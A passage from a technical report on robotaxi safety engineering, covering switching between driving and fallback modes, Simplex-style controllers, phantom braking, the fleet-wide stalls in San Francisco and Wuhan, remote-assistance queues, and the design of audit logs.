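|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.53 | Normal | 15 m/s | Holds its speed |
| 1 s | 0.48 | Degraded | 15 m/s | Brakes |
| 2 s | 0.47 | Degraded | 12 m/s | Brakes |
| 3 s | 0.52 | Normal | 9 m/s | Accelerates |
| 4 s | 0.54 | Normal | 11 m/s | Accelerates |
| 5 s | 0.49 | Degraded | 13 m/s | Brakes |
| 6 s | 0.46 | Degraded | 10 m/s | Brakes |
| 7 s | 0.51 | Normal | 7 m/s | Accelerates |
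| 8 s | 0.53 | Normal | 9 m/s | Accelerates |
| 9 s | 0.48 | Degraded | 11 m/s | Brakes |

The score stays between 0.46 and 0.54, so the view hardly changes, and noise alone could explain the differences. The robotaxi still changes mode every two seconds, which engineers call chattering. If a driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds after the robotaxi first brakes and then brakes equally hard, the gap between the cars shrinks by almost 8 meters. The robotaxi brakes again four seconds after it first braked, perhaps just as the driver behind has begun to speed up.

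### Ways to break the cycle

The simplest remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold for leaving normal driving and a higher one for resuming it. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60, the car in the table would slow down once and stay slow. When the view really clears, the higher threshold delays the car's return to normal speed, by five seconds if the score rises by 0.02 a second.

A developer could also separate the thresholds by lowering the one for leaving normal driving to 0.40. The car would then hold its speed for every reading in the table, but it would react later to real danger. If thickening fog lowered the score by 0.05 a second, the car would start braking two seconds later, after traveling another 30 meters. Raising the threshold for resuming normal driving is therefore safer.

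A minimum time in the degraded mode works in a similar way. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) describes a system that returns control to a learned controller only after the risk has been acceptable for *T* seconds, and proves that the system's convergence guarantee still holds with this condition. If *T* were three seconds, the car in the table would never resume normal driving, because its score never stays above 0.50 for that long. After a real recovery, the car would drive slowly three seconds longer than necessary.

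A minimum time in normal driving would be far more dangerous. Suppose the car had to drive normally for three seconds after each return to that mode, and a child ran into the road after half a second. The car would wait another 2.5 seconds before responding and could travel nearly 38 meters in that time. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) rejects minimum-time rules for its controller because they are incompatible with the controller's safety guarantee. Waiting for consecutive alarms also delays the first response, though usually by much less.

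Developers can make the transfer of control smoother by mixing the two controllers' commands:

*u = (1 − σ) × normal command + σ × fallback command*

As *σ* rises from 0 to 1, the fallback gradually takes over. This avoids a jolt but weakens the initial braking. If the fallback brakes at 4 meters per second squared and *σ* takes one second to reach 1, a car at 15 meters per second needs about 35 meters to stop instead of 28.

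Blending two safe commands can also produce an unsafe one. If the normal planner steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal blend may send the car straight into it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that conflicting commands can cancel out, which makes it hard to prove that blended control is safe. A car should therefore blend commands when it returns to normal driving, but switch at once in an emergency.

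A cap on retries limits how many times the car may resume normal driving before it must move to a minimal risk condition. If the third slowdown within a minute triggers the cap, the car in the table reaches it at nine seconds, after eight seconds of braking and accelerating over 84 meters. A lower cap would stop the switching sooner, but a few passing shadows could then end the trip.

The strictest remedy is a stop that only a person can release. It suits cases in which moving again could kill someone, such as the Cruise crash, where the car pulled over with a woman underneath it. However, a false alarm can hold the car in traffic until someone responds, and that person may not be able to help. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) describes a Waymo vehicle that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its road. It called remote staff twice, but their help made the problem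 worse, and a roadside team resolved it after a delay of more than ten minutes.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

These remedies reduce how often a car switches, but a developer also has to decide how late it can safely switch. The Simplex architecture provides a rule for this. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally developed it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. An untrusted controller, such as a learned planner, does most of the driving because it performs better, with a simple, verified controller as a trusted backup. A decision module keeps the untrusted controller in control only while the backup could still take over safely.

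The recoverable set contains all the situations from which the trusted controller can keep the car safe. Suppose the trusted controller can only brake in a straight line, at 4 meters per second squared, and a truck is standing in the lane ahead. If the car is traveling at 16 meters per second, its braking distance is 32 meters, so the situation is recoverable only if the truck is at least that far away. If the truck is 31 meters away, the trusted controller can no longer prevent the crash. A decision module that waits for a collision to look imminent would therefore switch too late.

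The module must also allow for the time between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution: shrinking the recoverable set by the most the situation can change before the next check. With ten checks a second, the car covers 1.6 meters between them, so the module should switch when the truck is 33.6 meters away. As with the speed caps for poor visibility, slow brakes or a slippery road increase the distance the car needs, and a module that doesn't account for them will switch too late.

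Other road users make the set harder to calculate. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a Simplex system that predicts the areas its own car and another vehicle could occupy, and switches if those areas overlap. The system assumes that the other vehicle will keep its speed and direction for a short time, so a sudden swerve could make the prediction wrong.

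Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, tested the design on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 meter of its planned path along a sidewalk. The trusted controller steered toward a point one meter ahead on the path. The researchers trained two learned controllers and deliberately stopped training one of them early, so that it would behave unsafely. They ran each arrangement 30 times on a simulated track with sharp corners:

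| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| The same controller with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Learned, training stopped early | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| The same controller with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Trusted controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

On this track, Simplex kept both learned controllers within the limit, but the robot was hardly faster than with the trusted controller alone. One reason was that the trusted controller stayed in charge for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch, the longest recovery time in the researchers' simulations. On a gently curving track, Simplex rarely if ever had to replace the fully trained controller and barely slowed the robot.

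In their 2026 design, Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed time with hysteresis based on the robot's position and heading. They calculate an error score, *V*, and prove that the trusted controller is stable wherever *V* is at most *c*. The learned controller regains control only when

*V ≤ α × c*

where *α* is between 0 and 1. A smaller *α* makes chattering less likely but keeps the learned controller waiting longer. The design also has several trusted controllers, and during a recovery the module may switch only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time. Because the list is finite, the robot can't cycle among them. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, fast enough to check every command.

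### How much time to leave between switches

Switching can make a system unstable even if each controller would be stable on its own. In 1999, João Hespanha and Stephen Morse published a condition that rules this out. Suppose two controllers both steer a car toward the center of its lane. For each controller, engineers define a Lyapunov function, a score that combines the car's sideways and heading errors, falls while that controller drives, and reaches zero when the car is centered and straight. The car remains stable if

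*average time between switches > ln(μ) ÷ λ*

Here *λ* is the guaranteed rate at which the score shrinks between switches, so after *t* seconds without a switch it is at most *e^(−λt)* times its starting value. *μ* is the largest factor by which the score can rise at a switch. The score can rise even though the car doesn't jump, because the two functions weigh the same errors differently. For example, one may put more weight on heading.

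If *μ* is 4 and *λ* is 0.5 per second, the threshold is

*ln(4) ÷ 0.5 = 1.386 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds*

The score falls to a quarter of its value in 2.8 seconds, which cancels a fourfold rise at the next switch. If the car switches every four seconds, each cycle multiplies the upper limit on the score by 4 × *e*⁻², or 0.54, so the error shrinks toward zero. If it switches every two seconds, the factor is 4 × *e*⁻¹, or 1.47, so the limit grows and no longer guarantees stability. The car might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

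The condition uses an average, so it allows occasional bursts of switching. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) gives the definition as

*N ≤ N₀ + T ÷ τ*

where *N* is the number of switches in any period of length *T*, *τ* is the average time between switches, and *N₀* is the allowance for a burst. With *N₀* at 3 and *τ* at 2.8 seconds, a car could switch up to 13 times in 28 seconds. A developer who has found a safe minimum time by some other method can't simply use it as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a time that guarantees stability as a minimum fails to do so as an average.

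A Simplex car must be able to switch away from its learned planner whenever danger appears, so it can raise the average time between switches only by keeping the trusted controller in control for longer. If the learned planner might drive for only 0.1 seconds, the trusted controller would have to drive for about 5.5 seconds for the two switches in each cycle to average 2.8 seconds apart.

A stable system can still be unsafe, because it can do harm before it settles. Suppose a car has 0.8 meters of free space on each side within its lane and swings 1.2 meters off center, then 0.6, then 0.3. The car is stable because the swings are shrinking, but the first one takes it into the next lane. The state a system settles into can also be dangerous, as when a car stands still in a fast lane at night.

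The theorem is also hard to apply to learned planners. Engineers would need to find a Lyapunov function for the planner and prove that its score shrinks at a known rate in every scene the car might encounter. Nobody has a practical way to prove this for a planner like Alpamayo's, which has billions of learned parameters. Some planners may not be stable, in which case no valid *λ* exists.

Engineers could estimate *λ* and *μ* from test drives, but the tests may not include the worst case. This happened even with the sidewalk robot's simple trusted controller. After 1,190,700 simulations, Jäger and colleagues calculated that the robot would stray at most 0.681 meters during a recovery. With the undertrained controller, it strayed 0.936 meters, because their random test paths had no corners as sharp as those on the track.

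The theorem also assumes that all the modes aim for the same state. This version doesn't cover the robotaxi driving toward the sun, which has different target speeds in its normal and degraded modes. Hysteresis and minimum times can still reduce its braking, but the developer has to test them without relying on this proof.

### Needless braking on real roads

Public evidence rarely shows whether chattering caused a particular car to brake, but it does show the effects of needless braking. In the largest investigation, NHTSA examined "phantom braking" in Tesla's driver-assistance systems. It opened the case in February 2022 and closed it on June 29, 2026, without requiring action from Tesla. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the case covered 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the agency. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds at highway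 speed, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. Many described sunny roads with shadows.

Those figures are consistent with anything from mild slowing, at 1.5 meters per second squared, to nearly an emergency stop, at 9. NHTSA identified no collisions, possibly because most following drivers had enough room. If a car loses 20 mph and the driver behind copies its braking 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by about 13 meters. At 65 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has 58 meters, but a tailgater might have less than 13. The Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi.

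Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem, but complaints had also risen with publicity, so the decline doesn't measure how well the updates worked. NHTSA closed the case because it found little demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

A complete stop in a live lane is more dangerous than a brief loss of speed. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public can't tell whether phantom braking, a fallback or something else stopped the cars.

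Hard braking can also injure the people inside. By early September 2026, TechCrunch had reported on injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, using data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. The data included more than 20 injuries, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. It also describes a driver in Phoenix who couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason.

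Zoox drivers described repeated hard braking, sometimes for road debris that didn't exist. Some of their cars also stopped suddenly when an internal problem shut down the whole driving system, which the drivers called a "nogo" event. These events are the clearest evidence in this report that a safety response can be dangerous, because the cars were reacting to their own faults. Zoox told reporters that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven.

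Nobody can calculate a reliable injury rate from these records. The data are incomplete because OSHA's reporting rules are narrow, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. The records also include braking that may have prevented a crash.

Wan and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, built PlanFuzz, a tool that tests driving software for needless stops. It places ordinary objects, such as boxes and parked bicycles, where they shouldn't affect a car's decision, then searches for positions that make the car stop or abandon a maneuver. The team ran it on three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine flaws. Seven could stop a car permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

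One Autoware planner required 1.2 meters of clearance on each side of the car. A car two meters wide therefore needed 4.4 meters, which is wider than an ordinary lane. In simulation, the car stopped about 10 meters before two cardboard boxes that were outside its lane, and was still there half an hour later. The researchers then drove a real car by hand past a box and a trash can beside a marked lane. When they ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data, it output a stop decision for every frame.

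At a four-way stop, Apollo treated two bicycles parked near the road as traffic that had arrived first, and waited for them indefinitely. Apollo had timeouts meant to end such waits, but they didn't work when there were two bicycles. A developer therefore can't assume that a timeout will free a stuck car without testing it in situations like this.

Engadget says research from Irvine shows that self-driving cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects. If it means this study, it overstates the result. The researchers deliberately searched for arrangements of objects that open-source software from 2022 or earlier handled badly, so they did not measure how often such stops occur or how deployed robotaxis behave.

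One of the nine flaws was probably a programming error. The other eight came from overly cautious settings or rules, which are harder to correct because a smaller safety margin could let the car hit someone. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, but leave the design of such a rule to future work. The rule could let a car creep past a box that it would have to avoid by more than a meter at full speed.

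## Preventing one fault from stopping a whole fleet

A robotaxi that stops in its lane when unsure usually blocks the lane for a few minutes, and other drivers go around it. When 100 robotaxis stop for the same reason, they may also block the detours and the tow trucks that come to move them.

When one event disables many units that would otherwise fail separately, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck in any given hour. If the cars fail independently, fewer than one gets stuck per hour on average, and the chance of ten or more in the same hour is about 1 in 70 million. But a fleet shares its software, maps, mobile network, cloud servers, depots and remote staff. A fault in any of these, or a storm or power cut across a city, can stop hundreds of cars at once, however reliable each car is by itself.

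### San Francisco, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that they can cross, and wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The city's transportation agency responded with records from dispatchers, firefighters and transit staff in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

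| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
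| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of stuck cars reach their peak |

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. That account fits poorly with the incident at the substation and with a public complaint, described in Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, about a stalled Waymo car at around 2:30 pm.

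Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, an average of about two for each of the 829 cars in the area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing, SFCTA (2026), both describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. In more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest, about 60 cases.

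The stalled cars added to the work of an already busy emergency center, which received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Its dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed the hotline too. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, up from six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency considers these figures too low because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

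There had been a warning during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so most crossings evidently caused no trouble. Poor connections may have made the delays worse, since the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays only to the number of requests.

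Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address the cause of the December backlog, but the regional marker is another input that every car shares. If staff mark the wrong area, all the cars there may send too few requests at the same time. Each car should still check independently that the signal is dark and that cross traffic is giving way.

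The marker also doesn't address other triggers. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks show, and the gridlock trapped transit shuttles, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). In his letter about it, the mayor blames crowds and heavy traffic.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan without pulling over. Reuters (2026) reports that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some of the cars stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with their hazard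 lights blinking.

The trigger is less certain than in San Francisco. EVMagz reported that police gave "system malfunction" as a preliminary finding and that Apollo Go's customer service blamed network problems. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication breakdown the more likely cause, in Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that a cloud fault or a software flaw had activated a "safe stop" in every car. Baidu had not published a cause when these reports appeared. If the analysts are right, each car behaved as designed, and the design failed because nobody had planned for 100 safe stops at once.

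Apollo Go gave no figures for its staff's workload, but passengers' accounts suggest that staff could not cope. AP reports that one passenger's screen showed "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes." Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Five minutes may be a fair estimate when one car breaks down, but when 100 do, the screen should replace that fixed estimate with one calculated from the actual queue, or give no time at all.

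Police, transport officials and company staff went out to the stranded cars. The doors opened, but heavy traffic made some passengers hesitate to leave, according to GDN Online. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a woman rescued by passing traffic police said Apollo Go had still charged her the full fare. Police reported no injuries, although one video appeared to show a collision on a highway.

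Apollo Go suspended service in the city and then gradually resumed it. Its customer service declined to give Jiemian details, so outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the fault or only restarted the cars.

### How long the last car waits

Neither company has published enough data to reconstruct its queue, but a simple example shows how a backlog forms. Suppose 600 cars ask for help at once, and 25 staff take one minute to answer each request. The last car gets its answer after

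*600 × 1 ÷ 25 = 24 minutes*

and the average car after 12.5 minutes. The table compares some ways to shorten the delay. It assumes that automatic answers are instant and that staff help cars in traffic lanes first.

| Arrangement | Last answer | Cars waiting in a lane | Last lane clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 staff, no other measures | 24 min | 600 | 24 min |
| 50 staff | 12 min | 600 | 12 min |
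| 25 staff, software answers 80% of requests | 5 min | 120 | 5 min |
| 25 staff, 90% of cars can leave the lane alone | 24 min | 60 | 3 min |
| 25 staff, both of these measures | 5 min | 12 | 1 min |

Hiring is the least efficient remedy, because responding to every car within two minutes would take 300 people. Cars that can leave the lane by themselves do the most to keep the street clear, though their passengers still wait up to 24 minutes.

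A blackout lasts for hours, so new requests keep arriving. If cars send 30 requests a minute and staff can answer 25, the backlog grows by five a minute and reaches 300 after an hour. The next car to ask then waits 12 minutes. If each person answers one request a minute, adding six staff at that point would stop the growth but take five hours to clear the backlog, while adding 15 would clear it in half an hour. Adding those six at the start would have prevented the backlog, which is why an early alert is useful. A real queue may grow faster, since a stalled car holds up others that may then ask for help.

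### What companies disclosed about their remote staff

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they staff remote assistance. Two replied that month, Waymo and the driverless-truck company Aurora. Aurora (2026) gave the locations of its two sites, Texas and Pennsylvania, but not the number of staff.

Waymo wrote that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines, at four sites that can take over one another's work. Waymo says agents normally answer a car's request for help in seconds, and that the car resolves most requests before an agent replies.

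If all 829 cars in the San Francisco outage had each asked one question at the same time, and all 70 agents had ignored every other city and taken a minute per question, the last car would have waited 12 minutes for its answer, though 70 agents may be plenty on a normal day. Nobody outside the company can make a better estimate, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

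The senator's office criticizes Waymo for its slower connection to the Philippines, where a signal takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way, compared with 150 from its US centers. The extra tenth of a second could matter if an agent's view of the road is out of date, but it is trivial in a mass outage, when the wait is several minutes.

The letters also reveal a gap in the fallback for lost contact. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection to remote staff, but in San Francisco, cars waiting for an overloaded agent stayed at the intersection. Under Aurora's broader rule, a truck that gets no response, for whatever reason, must carry out a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway. A robotaxi should likewise treat a long wait for a response as a lost connection.

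The other five companies replied in March. Zoox described the most direct protection against a growing queue. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff, transfers work to another center or makes fewer robotaxis available. It did not disclose the thresholds for these steps. Motional and May Mobility each had only one center, so a power cut at either company's center could remove all of that company's remote help.

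### Keeping a fault from spreading

A staged release limits how many cars a faulty update can reach. The company might install new software in 30 of its 3,000 cars, watch them for several days, extend the update to 300, and only then send it to the rest. If the first cars malfunction, the company rolls them back to the previous version. Each car should keep that version in its own storage, because the fault may have cut its connection.

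The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the problem. Suppose an update makes a car stop once in every 1,000 hours of driving. Thirty cars that each drive ten hours a day for three days accumulate 900 hours, so the chance of at least one such stop is

*1 − e^(−0.9) = 59 percent*

With 300 cars, it is above 99.9 percent. Staging will not reveal a fault that appears only in a blackout unless one happens, so engineers have to simulate a blackout before the release. Changes to maps, server software and remote settings need stages too, since they can reach the whole fleet within minutes. But staging an urgent repair leaves most cars with the old fault in the meantime. Waymo described its changes after the outage as fleet-wide updates but did not say whether it released them in stages.

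A limit on cars per area keeps the number of simultaneous requests within what the staff can handle. If 25 staff take a minute per answer and the company wants the last car to wait no more than three minutes, it can allow

*25 × 3 ÷ 1 = 75 cars*

in any area where one event could confuse them all. If software can reliably answer 80 percent of the questions, the limit rises to 375. Single streets need limits as well. The president of San Francisco's firefighters' union told KQED that Waymo cars sometimes travel in a line, and that when the first one gets confused, the rest stop behind it. Dispatch software could prevent this by sending other cars elsewhere as soon as one stalls.

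Local fallback means the car can get out of the way without a network. A car with working sensors can still detect the road after losing its connection, so it should normally continue to a legal parking place, using maps and rules stored on board. But if 100 cars lose contact at once and head for the nearest curb, they may fill it and block the lane beside it. The company could assign each car a different parking area in advance, away from fire stations and main emergency routes. It shouldn't rely on depots, since Waymo's facilities lost power during the San Francisco blackout.

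Spare staff are useful only if the same event can't disable them. They need separate buildings, power and network connections. The people who answer the emergency hotline should not also be handling requests from the cars. An analysis from Stanford CIS recommends planning for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews together. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, along with tabletop exercises and, on request, drills on the road.

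A good drill would cut the network to a group of test cars, send 600 simulated requests to the staff, and have a real dispatcher call the hotline. The company would then measure how long it takes to clear the last blocked lane and how long the dispatcher waits to reach a person. A California law limits that wait to 30 seconds from July 2026. The drill should also include the retrieval crews. If 20 crews need half an hour for each car, moving 60 cars takes an hour and a half, and longer if the crews are stuck in the same traffic jam.

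## Designing a regular audit: records, samples and triggers

A drill measures how a fleet copes on one day with one version of its software. The next update may change how the cars drive, how their text relates to their driving and how often they ask for help, so somebody has to repeat the tests. The table below combines the methods above into one audit. The limits in the last column are starting points, and a company would have to set and justify its own.

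| Item | Question | Evidence | Test | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the stated reason affect the driving? | Recorded inputs, model and random seed | Reverse, swap and paraphrase the text, then replan | Reversing the text moves the path no more than a paraphrase does, but the company presents the text as the reason |
| Grounding | Are the text's claims about the scene true? | Text, video and lidar data | Two people label random texts without seeing the trajectories | Too many false texts for any one maneuver |
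| Monitor errors | How many bad plans does the monitor miss, and how many good ones does it flag? | Plans with and without alarms | Compare the alarms with human labels | Either rate is above its limit |
| Fallback | Does the car stay safe after a fault? | Simulator and test-track recordings | Inject every fault on a written list | One unsafe outcome |
| Mode switches | Does the car keep starting and ending its safety response? | Log of mode changes | Count the switches per minute and per hour | Three slowdowns within a minute |
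| Messages | Was each message true when it appeared? | Screen and speaker log, sensor data | Check each value and reason against a source outside the VLA | Any false message about whether the car will move, or 1 percent false overall |
| Fleet drill | Can staff clear the streets when many cars need help? | Request, call and retrieval logs | Cut the network to test cars and send hundreds of requests | A lane stays blocked, or a dispatcher waits, longer than the limit |
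| Records | Can an outsider reconstruct a decision? | Complete logs for random moments | Rerun the decision from the log | An item is missing, or the rerun gives a different trajectory |

An auditor shouldn't average the eight results, because accurate messages can't make up for a fallback that doesn't work when a camera fails. The standard for the faithfulness item depends on what the company claims. A company that treats the model's text as a by-product, and tells passengers and investigators so, can pass this item even if the text has no effect on the driving.

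Injecting a fault means causing it on purpose. Software can blank a camera, freeze its last image, delay the trajectory by half a second, insert a false text or cut the network. Testers should inject faults at bad moments, such as halfway through a lane change, and sometimes two at once. They also need to write down beforehand what the car ought to do, or they may be tempted to accept whatever it does.

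### What the Molly problem requires of a log

In the Molly problem, an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, so the car is the only source of information about the crash. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* presents the scenario as an alternative to the trolley problem, the dilemma about whom a vehicle should hit when it can't avoid hitting someone. The Molly problem is about what should happen after the crash, which depends on what the car recorded.

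According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, 296 people aged 18 to 73 answered a survey about the Molly problem. Of these, 97 percent expected the software to be aware of the collision and 94 percent expected it to stop the car there. Balcombe (2021), who chaired the ITU group that developed the problem, reports that most people expected the software to recall the time of the collision (99 percent), whether the car had detected Molly (96 percent), whether it had detected her as a human (91 percent), when it identified the risk (93 percent) and when it acted to reduce the risk (98 percent). Swissinfo reports that most respondents also wanted data from near collisions.

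These figures may not represent the general public. ITU invited anyone who visited its web page to take part, and three quarters of the 296 respondents favored traveling in self-driving vehicles. The answers also reflect what people expect cars to do, which may differ from what cars do. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) describes survey research in which most people thought self-driving cars would call the police, stop and record the scene after a crash, although nothing guaranteed that they could. People were less willing to pay for this equipment than to say they wanted it, so ITU suggests that regulation might be necessary.

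To answer the questions about Molly, an investigator would need seven kinds of record:

| Record | What to keep | What it could establish about Molly |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Camera, lidar and radar data on one shared clock | Whether she was in view, and from when |
| Software version | Model, settings, map, prompt and random seed | Whether a rerun reproduces the decision |
| Explanation | The generated text, and exactly what appeared on each screen | Whether the text mentioned her before the impact |
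| Trajectory | Every plan, and the steering and braking that followed | When the car began to avoid her |
| Alarms | Every score from every check, including those too low to raise an alarm | Whether a monitor detected the danger and the car drove on |
| Mode changes | The time, the cause and the controller in charge | Whether a fallback started, and whether the car moved again |
| Remote inputs | Requests, answers, delays and the images staff saw | Whether a person told the car to proceed |

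The camera and brake records need a shared clock because a car moving at 15 meters per second covers 1.5 meters in a tenth of a second. If their timestamps are misaligned by a tenth of a second, an investigator could conclude that the car braked before Molly came into view.

A VLA like Alpamayo has no separate list of objects to search and may brake for Molly without including her in its explanation, so an investigator may have no direct way to tell when the car detected her. The investigator could instead edit Molly out of the recorded video, rerun the approach and find the first moment when the planned path differs from the original. As in other object-removal tests, this needs a control edit elsewhere in the picture.

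### How much to keep

Trajectories and text take up little space. A car that makes ten plans a second, each with 64 pairs of four-byte numbers, generates about 18 megabytes of trajectories an hour. Four cameras each taking ten images a second would generate about 54 gigabytes an hour, uncompressed and at the image size that Alpamayo-R1 uses. A company can therefore keep the text, trajectories, alarms and mode changes from every trip, but will probably keep full sensor data only for selected periods.

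Some of those periods should be chosen at random. If the car saves images only after an alarm or a crash, an auditor has no images for checking drives where no monitor raised an alarm. Heavy compression may also prevent a rerun from reproducing the original decision, since even ordinary camera noise can change Alpamayo-R1's text.

UN drafters have specified the minimum data to record for crashes. Their data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the automated driving system (ADS) turns on or off, leaves its operational design domain or starts a fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. It also records continuous vehicle and sensor data around triggering events such as collisions. The British transport research company TRL explains that these records help determine who was responsible for the driving and whether the fallback followed the correct procedure.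 GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) contains a correction, proposed in April 2026, that would require images from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it. The UN adopted the regulation in June, after further changes to its recording provisions (listed in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

A seven-second window would cover the last full Alpamayo plan before an impact, because each plan is slightly shorter than that. It would miss false text that began half a minute earlier and gradually changed the car's speed. It might also end before the car started moving again with someone underneath. An audit log should therefore run from well before the event until people have taken charge of the scene.

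Investigators must also be able to read the log without the company's help. Draft UN guidance calls for stored data to be retrievable through an interface that meets a publicly available standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A company could go further by sending a digital fingerprint of each log to an outside body as soon as the car saves it. Anyone could then detect later changes to the log, but not data left out of the original.

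### Why text written afterwards is weaker evidence

Text that a car generated before a crash may be false or unrelated to its driving, but nobody could have fitted it to the outcome. Text written afterwards can be fitted to the outcome, because the person or model writing it usually has the information that the car hit someone and may produce a reason that makes the preceding seconds seem sensible. Huang and colleagues found that texts written with knowledge of the driver's future path contain severe hallucinations more often.

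The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. When Atakishiyev and colleagues gave Video-LLaVA a clip with no traffic light and asked a deliberately misleading question, the model described a red light. An investigator who asks "Why did the car fail to notice the girl?" assumes that the car didn't detect her, when it may have detected her and chosen a bad path.

Rerunning the same model from the log and then doing an intervention test on its text gives better evidence than asking another model for a new explanation. The log should label every explanation with the model or person that wrote it, when they wrote it and what inputs were available. Explanations written later can still help an investigator search thousands of hours of video for similar scenes.

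### How many samples an auditor needs

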